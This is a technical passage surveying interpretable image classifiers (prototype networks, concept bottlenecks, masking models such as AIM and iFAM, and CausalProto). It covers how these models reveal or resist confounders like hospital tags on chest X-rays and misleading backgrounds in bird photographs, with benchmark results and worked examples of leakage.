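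If the model has a separate score for "benign", the patch may appear as positive evidence on the map for that score, and the reader can find it by checking both maps. This doesn't work for chest X-ray models that score each disease but not its absence. In these models, a tag that lowers the score for cardiomegaly doesn't appear on any positive map. MedicalPatchNet's map of patch values avoids the problem by showing evidence for a disease in red and evidence against it in blue.

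Negative values can be hard to interpret, however. Wolf and colleagues saw them in the corners of some of SIC's support images and attributed them to a temperature that was too low. Retraining with a higher temperature helped. Hospitals often put their tags in the corners of X-rays, so an assessor needs paired images to tell a confounder from a badly chosen temperature.

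## Models that reason with prototypes or named concepts

A map of regional contributions shows which parts of an image produced a score, but a reader still has to work out what those parts contain and whether the same thing matters in other images. A prototype model instead computes its score by adding up terms for learned image parts, such as a heart border that resembles the one in a particular training X-ray. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "enlarged heart", and computes its score from those. By design, each term in these models has the same meaning for every image, so a developer can read the list of terms for a whole class before anyone uses the model and may find a confounder, such as a hospital tag, among them.

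### ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet, which popularised prototype models for images, starts with an ordinary convolutional network that turns the image into a coarse grid of latent patches. Each latent patch is a list of numbers, and the model also learns a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. It compares every latent patch z with every prototype pₘ:

similarity = log((‖z − pₘ‖² + 1) ÷ (‖z − pₘ‖² + ε))

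Here ‖z − pₘ‖² is the squared distance between the two lists, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and an exact match gives 9.21. The highest similarity anywhere on the grid becomes the prototype's score sₘ. The score for class c is a weighted sum of these:

y_c = w_c1 s₁ + w_c2 s₂ + … + w_cn sₙ

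Each class has its own prototypes. Training pulls the latent patches of each class's images towards that class's prototypes and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of its class, so every prototype can be shown as part of a real image. The explanation shows this image part beside the matching part of the new image.

If most films of ill patients carry a tag, one of the prototypes for "ill" may well be a picture of the tag. Suppose that on a new film the heart-border prototype scores 1.5 and the tag prototype scores 3, each with a weight of 1. The explanation then attributes two thirds of the total to the tag. This clearly shows that the model relies on the tag, but nothing in the design discourages it from doing so.

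Explanations usually show only a few of a model's prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet on the CUB bird photographs with 2,000 prototypes. On an average image, 1,348 of them scored at least a tenth as high as the strongest. Most of these did not affect any given class, because 99.3% of the weights linking prototypes to classes were zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per class. An explanation that shows five would omit most of those 14. About one in five of the nonzero weights was negative, so an explanation that shows only supporting prototypes also omits evidence against the class.

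### PIP-Net

PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. Each of the network's output channels serves as a prototype, and at every grid position a softmax converts the channel values into shares that add up to 1:

aₘ = exp(zₘ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_D))

This encourages the network to assign each position to a single prototype. The score sₘ is again the highest value of aₘ on the grid, so it lies between 0 and 1. The class score is the same weighted sum as in ProtoPNet, except that no weight can be negative. A penalty during training pushes most weights to zero.

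PIP-Net's classifier works like a scoring sheet. If a heart border adds 3 points to "ill" and a tag adds 4, an X-ray with both scores 7 for "ill". A prototype can't subtract points, so if a coloured patch makes the model miss a melanoma, the sheet must show it adding points to "benign". Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net had about 68 active prototypes per bird image, far fewer than ProtoPNet, and that its accuracy was 74%, compared with 70% for ProtoPNet. Their training setup differed from those in the original papers, and they expected the difference to lower accuracy.

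Before PIP-Net learns the classes, it learns to assign two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype. The alterations include changes in brightness and colour. This should make it harder for the model to use a slight colour difference between scanners, but it doesn't stop the model from using a tag, because the tag is still recognizable in both versions.

### Concept bottleneck models

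A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder g turns the image x into a score for each named concept, and a predictor f computes the class from those scores:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

If f is a weighted sum, the explanation is a short list of concepts with their scores and weights. Training requires images labeled with both their concepts and their class.

An explanation based on named concepts can include a confounder only if someone has made it a concept. If "hospital tag" is one of the concepts, a large weight on it reveals the problem. If it isn't, the tag can still affect the prediction by changing the score of another concept, such as "enlarged heart". The explanation then looks medically sensible even though the tag produced the prediction.

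### Results on TravelingBirds

Two related models have improved robustness by limiting which features each class can use. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, train an ordinary network, keep 50 of its 2,048 features, and connect each class to about five of them. Each feature value is the average of a feature map over all positions. The class scores are

y = Wf + b

where f contains the 50 feature values, b is a constant for each class, and every entry of W is −α, 0 or α for a single number α. The developers then retrain the network with W fixed so that the features adapt to their classes. They repeat the selection of connections and the retraining four times.

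QPM, a later model by some of the same researchers, selects the features and connections by solving a single optimisation problem. It favours features that correlate with their classes and penalises features that duplicate each other. Every class gets exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, so the class's score is the sum of their values.

Both papers used TravelingBirds, with its shuffled backgrounds, to test robustness. In the Q-SENN paper's comparison with prototype models, and in most of the QPM paper's tests on birds, the researchers first cropped the images to the bird, which removes much of the misleading scene. Both papers also report results without this crop. The following accuracies are for ResNet-50, and all come from the QPM paper except Q-SENN's cropped result on TravelingBirds:

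| Model | CUB, not cropped | TravelingBirds, not cropped | CUB, cropped | TravelingBirds, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense network | 84.2% | 33.8% | 86.6% | 59.5% |
| PIP-Net | 74.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 75.0% | training failed | 79.4% | 38.1% |
| Q-SENN | 82.8% | 67.0% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| QPM | 82.9% | 64.7% | 85.1% | 75.7% |

Cropping raised the dense network's accuracy by 25.7 points on TravelingBirds but by only 2.4 on the original photographs, so most of the gain came from removing the confounder rather than from enlarging the bird. QPM's lead over the dense network fell from 30.9 points without cropping to 16.2 with it. The uncropped results are the better measure of robustness, and they show a larger advantage for QPM and Q-SENN. If a classifier depends on cropping, a person or another model must also draw a box around the object in every new image.

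The models rank differently by their drop in accuracy from CUB to TravelingBirds than by their accuracy on TravelingBirds alone. Without cropping, the drop was 15.5 points for PIP-Net, 15.8 for Q-SENN, 18.2 for QPM and 50.4 for the dense network. PIP-Net resisted the change of background about as well as Q-SENN, so Q-SENN's higher accuracy on TravelingBirds reflects its better recognition of birds in general. Small differences between these models mean little, since even the results reported for the same model vary. The Q-SENN paper reports 70.1% for PIP-Net on the cropped test, while the QPM paper reports 74.0%.

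The underlying network matters more, so a designer can't assume that the ResNet-50 result will carry over to another network. In the Q-SENN paper's tests on uncropped images, Q-SENN improved on the dense network by 27.9 points with ResNet-50, 14.5 with DenseNet-121 and 2.6 with Inception-v3. On cropped images, QPM gained 2.0 points with a small Swin transformer and lost 0.8 with a tiny one.

Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute Q-SENN's robustness to its limited capacity, since a model with so few connections can't learn every background. With 200 species, five features per species and 50 features in total, each feature serves 20 species on average, so a feature that detects one species' background is of little use for the other 19. A readable final layer doesn't provide this robustness by itself. When the researchers fitted a sparse final layer to the dense network's features without retraining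 them, accuracy on TravelingBirds was 36.0%, against 39.4% for the dense network in the same paper. Limiting Q-SENN's weights to three values also made it somewhat less robust, with an accuracy of 67.3% compared with 70.0% for the version with unrestricted weights.

But feature sharing can't be the whole explanation. ProtoPool shares about 200 prototypes among the species and did worse than the dense network on the cropped test, while PIP-Net did well even though many of its prototypes serve only one or a few species. TravelingBirds is also an easy test of sharing, because every species has a different confounder. In nature, gulls and terns both appear over water, so a model could share a "water" feature between them. Schlinge and colleagues found evidence of this on ordinary CUB photographs, where the explanations of ProtoPool and PIP-Net overlapped the background more than those of ProtoPNet,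 whose prototypes belong to single classes. In a task with two classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", a tag needs to predict only one of them, so sharing offers little protection.

Developers can also steer QPM away from the background by favouring features whose strongest response is far from the image's edge. When Norrenbrock and colleagues did this, accuracy on uncropped TravelingBirds rose from 64.7% to 68.9%, while accuracy on CUB fell by half a percentage point. The same preference might help a classifier ignore a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but not a chest drain in the middle.

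These results concern robustness, but the QPM paper also gives examples of disclosure. One model distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans by a single feature on the head and confuses the two breeds when the head is hidden. A reader of the class descriptions could have predicted these errors. But the hidden feature was a core feature, not a confounder, and a reader can predict errors from a confounder only if the model actually responds to the feature shown to the reader.

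### Pixels outside the displayed region

ProtoPNet's match to a prototype can depend on pixels outside the region it highlights. With a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches on a 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch corresponds to an area of 32 by 32 pixels. But many layers have mixed in information from neighbouring positions, so the patch's values can depend on pixels far outside that area. A tag in the corner could increase the similarity to a heart-border prototype while the explanation highlights only the heart, leading the reader to assume that the match depends on the heart border.

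ProtoPNet's original display enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image, and PIP-Net uses the same display. Schlinge and colleagues object that this assumes the network preserves spatial positions. They describe a test, based on earlier work on spatial misalignment, that checks whether the display covers everything relevant. It draws a box around the 5% of pixels that the explanation ranks highest, adds weak noise everywhere else, and measures how the prototype's score changes:

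similarity change = |score before − score after| ÷ score before

If noise outside the box lowers a score from 2.4 to 1.8, the similarity change is 0.25, so pixels outside the displayed region affected the match. The test also measures how far the box moves, as 1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to their combined area. A 60-by-60-pixel box that shifts sideways by 20 pixels scores 0.5.

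An assessor who has planted a tag as a confounder can make this test more specific by adding the tag, instead of noise, outside the box. If the heart-border prototype's score rises, the explanation leaves out part of the tag's effect. If the design works as intended, only the tag prototype's score should rise.

The part of an image that the explanation highlights may also shift when the image changes in ways a person would barely notice. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of whole images, the location of ProtoPool's best match tended to move, even though the overall pattern of similarities stayed fairly stable.

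One remedy is a better display of where each prototype's score comes from. Schlinge and colleagues trace the score back through the network to the pixels, which takes into account how the network computed it. But this is a backward method, like those that marked conspicuous watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiment whether or not the model relied on them. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest building QPM on a B-cos network. B-cos maps are complete but not local, so adding a tag to an image could still change the heart's contribution. A network with small patches like BagNet's would confine each latent patch to a known area of the image, but would lose the context around it.

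### Similarity to the network and to a person

An explanation of the form "this part looks like that prototype" works only if the network's measure of similarity matches a person's. The two can differ because the network compares lists of numbers. Two patches of lung might match because both contain a lesion or because both films have the same exposure, and the picture of the prototype doesn't show which. The Q-SENN and QPM papers both cite earlier studies that found a gap between the similarity these models compute and the similarity people perceive.

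Schlinge and colleagues also found signs of this gap. ProtoPNet's latent patches for different parts of a bird were close together, which they take to mean that the patches mostly encode general shape and colour. PIP-Net separated the parts much better, and its prototypes changed least under small alterations to the image, as expected from its training on pairs of altered images. This stability rules out some wrong readings of a prototype, such as "same exposure", but doesn't establish which reading is right.

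A single feature can also have several meanings. QPM distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by a feature that responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much higher this feature's value was in images where annotators had marked a red eye. For those two species, the difference was almost four times the feature's average value. Across all species, most of the difference disappeared because the feature also responded to other things in less similar birds. The researchers propose that QPM's features tend to have one meaning among similar classes and several overall, although they call the evidence anecdotal.

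A developer who has checked a shared feature on one class may approve it for all of them and miss a confounder. For example, a feature that means "red eye" for cowbirds could mean "water" for ducks. Checking the feature's strongest matches separately for each class would help to catch this. Researchers have also shown that prototype explanations can be deliberately manipulated.

### Leakage through concept scores

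Concept names seem to avoid the problem of interpretation, but a name guarantees nothing about the content of the score. Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains more information about the class, or about other concepts, than the true concept does. The following example has one concept, "enlarged heart", and a predictor that calls a patient ill when the concept's score exceeds 0.3:

| Film | Heart enlarged? | Concept score | Prediction |
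|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tag | no | 0.1 | healthy |
| Healthy, tag | no | 0.4 | ill (wrong) |
| Ill, no tag | yes | 0.6 | ill |
| Ill, tag | yes | 0.9 | ill |

The concept is correct on all four films at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so an assessor who checks only concept accuracy will find no fault. But the tag adds 0.3 to the score and causes the wrong diagnosis in the second row, although the explanation attributes that diagnosis to the heart.

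Joint training, which fits the encoder and the predictor together, can produce such scores because any class information that enters a concept score reduces the training error. The effect is strongest when the concepts are incomplete, meaning that even their true values would not determine the class. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) treats incomplete concepts as normal in practice.

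In the Q-SENN paper, a jointly trained concept bottleneck with ResNet-50 reached 36.9% accuracy on uncropped TravelingBirds, slightly below the dense network's 39.4%. With Inception-v3 it reached 51.8%, above the dense network's 47.9%. The advantage that *Concept Bottleneck Models* reported in 2020 therefore depends on the network. Leakage may explain the weak ResNet-50 result, but so may errors in predicting the concepts. When every bird of a species appears against the same kind of scene, the scene predicts the species' wing colour and beak shape as well as its name, so the encoder can learn the concepts from the background.

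One remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the predictor uses it. In the example, the score of 0.4 becomes 0 and the diagnosis becomes correct. Such strict bottlenecks tend to be less accurate when the concepts are incomplete. One way to check for the problem is to replace the predicted concept with its true value. If setting "enlarged heart" to 0 on the second film changes the diagnosis to healthy, the predictor had been using information in the score other than whether the heart was enlarged.

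### Whether some leakage is benign

Because strict bottlenecks lose accuracy, many newer models let extra information through on purpose. A hybrid model computes its prediction ŷ = f(ĉ, z) from the concept scores ĉ and a set of unnamed values z. A tag can then influence the diagnosis through z without changing any concept score, and correcting the concepts won't reveal that influence.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), whose argument Verghese and colleagues summarise, holds that such leakage can be benign. Here "benign" means that the model stays accurate and that correcting its concepts doesn't make its predictions worse. The argument requires two conditions, stated in terms of I(A; B | D), the information that A and B share once D is known:

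- Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The unnamed values Z contain all the information about the class Y that the image X offers beyond the true concepts C.
- Localisation: I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ). Each concept's score Ĉᵢ adds as much information about the class as the true concept Cᵢ does, given the others.

Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions don't guarantee that corrections are harmless. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average loss after the correction minus the average loss before it. For example, suppose the severity of a disease is 1, the encoder wrongly gives "enlarged heart" a score of 0, and the unnamed value z makes up for this with a 1. A predictor that adds the two outputs the correct severity, but when a doctor corrects the concept to 1, the output becomes 2.

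Their theorem gives cases in which the concept is wrong with probability p, localisation holds exactly, and the departure from sufficiency can be made arbitrarily small by making p small. Correcting the concept in these cases still raises the squared error by at least np, where n can be any positive number. This shows that correcting a concept can increase the error, but not how often it does. The error in the theorem is also measured on a numerical target and has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%.

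In experiments by Verghese and colleagues, correcting a model's concepts more often made its predictions worse when the concept set was less complete. Training the model to predict well after a user had corrected all the concepts reduced this harm when all were corrected, but didn't reliably prevent it when the user corrected only some. They therefore added a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the loss. Using both methods together greatly reduced the harm without losing accuracy.

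The label "benign" is misleading for confounders. In the training data, a tag provides information about the class that the named concepts don't contain. If nothing else in the image provides that information, sufficiency requires z to include the tag. A model can therefore meet both conditions, respond well to every correction and still miss ill patients at a hospital without tags. The unnamed values need the same paired-image tests as any black box.

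### Bottlenecks that imitate another model

Some developers build a readable model by training it to reproduce the outputs of an existing classifier. Suppose the existing classifier relies on the tag, and every ill patient in the training hospital has both an enlarged heart and a tag. A strict bottleneck could match all of the classifier's outputs using only "enlarged heart". The explanation would be true of the new model but would not show that the old one relies on the tag. If the concept scores leak information about the tag, the new model can also learn the shortcut, while its explanation still names the enlarged heart.

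The closest evidence in the TravelingBirds results is the sparse final layer on the dense network's features. The researchers fitted this layer to the class labels rather than to the dense network's outputs. It was still about as vulnerable to the change of background as the dense network itself, so making only the last step readable did not remove the shortcut.

Concept labels can also introduce shortcuts. Annotating thousands of images is expensive, so some developers use a trained model to label the concepts. If that model recognises "enlarged heart" partly by a tag on the X-ray, the concept bottleneck model learns the same mistake. Comparing its concept scores with the first model's labels won't reveal the mistake, because the two will agree. Detecting it requires at least some labels from people, ideally on X-rays where the tag and the disease don't occur together.

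### Compared with models that add up regions

A prototype or concept model gives the developer a description of each class that doesn't depend on a particular image. With MedicalPatchNet, a developer would have to look at many maps to notice that the same corner keeps appearing, whereas a prototype model would show the tag once, in its list of prototypes for "ill". The developer can also compare the descriptions of two classes directly, as with the Rottweiler and the Doberman. These models can lose little accuracy on tasks that require fine detail. QPM was 1.5 points below the dense network on cropped birds and 1.9 points below on ImageNet, whereas a BagNet with small patches lost about 25 points on dog breeds.

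The contributions of the prototypes or concepts add up to the class score, but each can depend on pixels anywhere in the image. These models therefore lack a patch model's guarantee that changing one region affects only that region's term. A patch model is safer when the likely confounders are small objects and the disease is visible in small areas. A prototype model is more useful when the classes differ in many parts and the developer wants to review all the prototypes in advance, provided that paired images confirm what each important prototype responds to. Concept bottlenecks also need concept labels, and are worth the extra labelling mainly when experts will correct the concepts during use and the suspected confounders can be among the concepts they see.

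## Models that block the confounder with masks or separate branches

In prototype and concept models, every term of the score has a readable meaning, but any pixel can still influence any term. Other designs restrict what the classifier receives, either by hiding part of the image with a mask or by sending the confounder into a separate branch of the network. A mask can also help explain a prediction by showing which parts of the image the classifier could use, but only if it is applied early enough in the network. Even then, the choice of mask can carry information about the hidden part.

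### Learning masks from class labels

AIM adds masks to an ordinary convolutional network and needs no labels beyond the image's class. The network processes an image in stages, each of which produces a coarser grid of features. At each stage that AIM uses, a small network called a mask estimator reads the feature grid S and outputs a mask B, with a 0 or a 1 for every position. The model then computes

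O = T(S) ⊙ B

where T is a few further layers and ⊙ multiplies position by position. AIM enlarges the coarsest masked grid to the size of the next finer one, adds the two, and repeats this down to a chosen stage. The final classifier uses only the combined grid.

The training signal comes from the class labels. Each stage has its own classifier, which works on the masked features, so training rewards the estimator for keeping positions that predict the class. On confounded datasets, a penalty also controls the size of the mask:

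penalty = (r − τ)²

Here r is the share of positions the mask keeps. The target τ starts at 1 and gradually falls to 0.35 or 0.25.

*AIM* compares the method with its backbone, a ConvNeXt-tiny network, on three bird datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and ordinary accuracy for TravelingBirds. The numbers in brackets are the share of attribution that falls on the bird, according to Grad-CAM:

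| Model | Waterbirds, 95% matching backgrounds | Waterbirds-100 | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% (68.3%) | 39.6% (57.2%) | 59.5% (74.4%) |
| AIM, down to stage 2, τ = 0.25 | 92.7% (75.0%) | 74.0% (58.0%) | 77.4% (85.0%) |
| AIM, down to stage 2, τ = 0.35 | 92.3% (71.7%) | 78.1% (68.5%) | 71.0% (77.7%) |
| AIM, down to stage 1, τ = 0.35 | 90.7% (63.0%) | 77.1% (57.2%) | 71.5% (72.6%) |

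Every version was much more robust than the backbone, but the explanations did not improve as much. In the bottom row, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 nearly doubled while the share of attribution on the bird stayed the same. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose but this share fell. These shares describe Grad-CAM's maps, not AIM's own masks. In a user study, participants preferred the AIM models' maps in 70.7% of cases, but this doesn't show that the maps reveal what the models rely on.

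*AIM* conjectures that a model forced to choose among features will keep those that generalise best. The training objective doesn't require this, since on Waterbirds-100 a mask over the water could satisfy the class labels and the size penalty as well as a mask over the bird. The preference for birds must come from something else, perhaps the backbone's earlier training on ImageNet. The size penalty would also do little to exclude a hospital tag that covers 2% of an X-ray, because the tag would fit easily into a mask that keeps 25% of the image. Neither bird dataset tests this case, because both use backgrounds as the confounder.

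In *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, Shu (2025) also derives a mask from class labels, but uses it only during training and tests the method on standard datasets without a planted confounder.

### Why the mask must act early and be binary

*AIM* masks features, which, like ProtoPNet's latent patches, already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Suppose a feature at the bird's position has the value bird + 0.5 × water. Setting all background positions to 0 leaves this feature unchanged, so the classifier still receives half of the water signal. A prediction can therefore depend on regions that the mask hides, even though *AIM* describes the relation between its masks and its predictions as "what you see causes what you get".

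A mask with values between 0 and 1 also lets information through, because only a weight of exactly 0 removes features completely. If the mask multiplies a tag's features by 0.01, a later layer can multiply them by 100 and recover the tag.

A single network that applies masks earlier is difficult to train. The researchers tried masking the output of each backbone stage before passing it to the next. Accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was 72.8% when masking began at stage 1, compared with 88.8% for the corresponding AIM model, and the masks tended to keep everything. A network that sees only part of the image from the start may lack the context it needs to find the object.

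*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of timing by comparing masks applied to the input image with masks applied to late features. The models obtained bird outlines from a segmentation network trained on human annotations. Masking the input gave 91.4% accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs and 88.8% on Waterbird200, which shows the same birds against misleading backgrounds. Masking late features gave 90.7% and 74.8%, which is 0.7 points lower on CUB and 14 points lower on Waterbird200.

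### A second network that sees only the selection

iFAM, a model by Aniraj and colleagues, uses one vision transformer to find the relevant regions and another to classify them. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others through weights called attention.

The selector takes the whole image as input and assigns every token to the background or to one of K object parts, which all classes share. Training combines the class labels with "part-shaping" losses that encourage coherent, distinct parts. The model then merges the K parts into a mask with sᵢ = 1 for each selected token and 0 for the rest.

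The second transformer, the predictor, adds a term Mᵢⱼ to the attention score between tokens i and j before converting the scores into weights:

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if sᵢ = sⱼ = 1, and −∞ otherwise

The conversion uses the exponential function, and e^(−∞) = 0, so hidden tokens have no weight in any layer. To train both transformers together, the researchers use the binary mask for the prediction and the selector's original soft weights for the gradient.

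They removed one component at a time, using four parts. MetaShift is a cat-and-dog task in which the training images show most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors, while all test images are indoors:

| Version | CUB | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Selector alone, with late masks | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
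| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |

Removing the second transformer lowered scores on the shifted backgrounds by 10 to 13 points, far more than replacing binary masks with soft ones did. But the soft masks were already close to binary, so the small difference doesn't show that soft masks are generally safe. The bottom row suggests that the part-shaping losses matter, but that version also had fewer parts.

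On the original Waterbirds data, iFAM reached 97.0% worst-group accuracy. Much of this came from its pretrained transformer, DINOv2, which reached 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. iFAM's design made a larger difference on Waterbird200, where fine-tuned DINOv2 scored 68.4%. It also helped on a test that puts ImageNet objects on new backgrounds. Replacing a background typical of the object's class with a random one lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for DINOv2 and 2.4 for iFAM.

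The second transformer also helped on chest X-rays, but worst-group performance remained poor. In the SIIM-ACR dataset, chest tubes often accompany pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The selector alone had an average AUC of 92.6% and a worst-group AUC of 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The full model had an average AUC of 92.1% and a worst-group AUC of 65.9%. Even with boxes around the true disease areas, the worst-group AUC was only 72.0%. A tube often lies in the same area as the collapsed lung, so a mask that keeps the lung may keep the tube too.

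### Information in the shape of the mask

The selector takes the whole image as input, so its choice of mask can carry information about the hidden part. Aniraj and colleagues write that the predictor cannot use any information outside the mask, but this is guaranteed only when the mask is fixed.

Suppose two bird species have identical heads and tails and differ only in their wings. In the training photographs, every bird of species A has a tag in the background and no bird of species B does. The selector keeps the head if it finds a tag and the tail if it doesn't. The predictor answers "A" when it receives a head and "B" when it receives a tail:

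| Photograph | Region kept | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, tag | head | A |
| Species A, no tag | tail | B (wrong) |
| Species B, tag | head | A (wrong) |
| Species B, no tag | tail | B |

Only the top and bottom rows occur in training, so training accuracy is 100%. Every mask lies entirely on the bird and excludes the tag, although the tag alone determines the prediction. An early, binary mask therefore doesn't prevent concealed reliance.

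Researchers first described the problem outside the study of confounders. *Have We Learned to Explain?* by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) shows that training a selector and a predictor together lets the selection encode the prediction. In one example, the selector kept only one pixel of each handwritten digit, yet the predictor reached optimal accuracy because the pixel's position identified the digit. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such selections "Trojan explanations" and tests for them in text classifiers by predicting the model's decision from the mask alone.

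Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a formal definition. Let x_S be the values of the selected features and y the class. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

In the bird example, if the species are equally common, seeing only the head gives species A a probability of 0.5. Knowing that the selector chose the head raises this to 1, so the selector leaks the label. A selector leaks features when its choice similarly reveals information about the values of hidden features, here the tag. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects. A selector that reads the whole image isn't restricted in this way. AIM's mask estimators also average over all positions,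 which gives every part of the mask access to the whole grid.

iFAM's part-shaping losses probably make a crude code like "head or tail" harder to learn, because they favour parts that look the same across the dataset. They don't rule out a subtler one. A mask over N tokens can take 2ᴺ forms, and reporting a tag requires only two, which could differ by a few tokens at the bird's edge. Joint training gives the selector an incentive to develop such a code, because gradients from the predictor reach it. Training the predictor on masks from a fixed, general-purpose object detector removes that incentive, although the predictor may still learn from accidental differences between the masks. On Waterbirds, this version had a worst-group accuracy of 95.2%, 1.8 points below iFAM.

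Paired images make leakage easy to detect in a model with early, binary masks. The assessor adds a tag and looks for images where the prediction flips even though the mask excludes the tag. Such a flip must come from a change in the mask. To confirm this, the assessor applies the untagged copy's mask to the tagged image, and the prediction returns to its original value. In AIM, the assessor would have to fix the masks at every stage, and any remaining effect would come from features that had already mixed in the tag.

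Jethani and colleagues propose another check, EVAL-X, which uses a separate predictor to estimate the class probabilities from any subset of the input. In the bird example, this predictor would output a probability of 0.5 when given only a head, so its accuracy would be far below the original model's. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector with such a predictor. Oosterhuis and colleagues object that REAL-X reduces leakage but does not guarantee its removal.

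Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector sees only the features it has already revealed, then either stops or reveals more, and it can't hide a feature again. If a confounding tag is not in the final selection, it can't have influenced any step that led there, so any tag that affects the prediction must appear in the mask, as disclosure requires. The drawback is that the selector has to start without seeing the image. On an X-ray, it might have to reveal many irrelevant regions before it found a small lesion, and all of them would appear in the explanation.

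### When the mask keeps the confounder

Even a mask without leakage only narrows down the evidence. If it keeps both the lung and a chest tube, it doesn't show which of them produced the diagnosis. To find out, the predictor needs its own explanation, for example from a patch model that classifies only the selected patches. A binary mask also gives all selected pixels the same rank, so an assessor can't compute the usual confounder sensitivity from it. The assessor can instead measure the share of the tag's pixels that the mask keeps. For a mask that keeps a quarter of the image, the chance level is 0.25. A comparison with a control model is still necessary.

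iFAM gives the user somewhat more than a single mask, because the object parts keep their meaning across images. When the researchers used eight parts on MetaShift, one of them consistently covered indoor furnishings, and worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 88.6% for four parts. Excluding that part from the predictor's input raised it to 81.7%. On the X-rays, one part covered the central chest, which often contains drainage tubes and rarely overlaps with pneumothorax. Removing it raised the worst-group AUC from 65.9% to 67.3% but lowered the average from 92.1% to 90.6%.

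This is evidence of disclosure, since a person can spot the unwanted part in a few images and measure its effect by removing it. Removing the unwanted part from the selector-only model raised worst-group accuracy by 1.3 points on MetaShift and left worst-group AUC on the X-rays unchanged, probably because other features still carried the removed part's information.

Aniraj and colleagues also suggest automating the search by removing each part in turn and excluding any whose removal improves validation accuracy. If the validation images share the training correlation, removing the confounder will lower accuracy and the procedure will keep it. The automated search therefore needs a balanced validation set. Without one, a person has to judge the parts.

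### A separate branch for confounders

A mask can't separate a confounder from a core feature when the two overlap, as when a ruler marking crosses a skin lesion. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed CausalProto to separate them within the network's features instead (*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*). One encoder turns the image into features Z_C, meant for pathology, and another turns it into features Z_S, meant for artefacts. Each group of features has its own prototypes.

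No label tells the model which features are artefacts. The training loss is

loss = classification + 0.1 × artefact clustering + 0.1 × pathology prototypes + 0.5 × I(Z_C; Z_S)

The clustering term spreads the artefact prototypes over different kinds of artefact, and the pathology term draws images towards the prototypes of their class. Training also minimises an estimated upper bound on I(Z_C; Z_S), the mutual information between the two sets of features, which is 0 if they are independent.

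To make a prediction, the model combines the image's pathology features with each of its 50 artefact prototypes s₁, …, s₅₀ and averages the results:

p(class) = [softmax(F(Z_C, s₁)) + … + softmax(F(Z_C, s₅₀))] ÷ 50

F is a small network that scores the classes. The calculation is meant to estimate how likely each disease would be if the lesion were equally likely to appear with any artefact. Because every image uses the same 50 prototypes, the artefacts in the image can affect the prediction only through Z_C.

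This protects the prediction only if Z_C contains no artefacts, and the loss doesn't ensure that. If a tag predicts the disease, including it in Z_C reduces the classification error, and the mutual information can still be 0 if Z_S describes something unrelated, such as overall brightness. The penalty can also discourage the correct separation. If half the patients are ill and a tag appears on 95% of ill patients' images and 5% of the others, the disease and the tag share about 0.71 bits of information. Features that correctly put the disease in Z_C and the tag in Z_S would share at least this much, so the loss would penalise them.

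Jia and colleagues tested CausalProto on three collections of skin images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class:

| Model | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 71.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| PIP-Net | 74.5% | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| CausalProto without the mutual-information penalty | 75.2% | 69.0% | 64.0% |
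| CausalProto | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

These are good results for ordinary diagnosis, but they don't measure robustness. The researchers used the datasets' standard splits and didn't plant a confounder, report worst-group accuracy or test on images from a different hospital. A model that stopped using a helpful shortcut would normally lose accuracy on test images that contain it, so the improvement may have another cause, such as less overfitting.

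The pathology prototypes had a reported "purity" of 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 for ProtoPNet. Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches images of one class, so a prototype of a confounding tag that appeared only on melanoma images would also have perfect purity.

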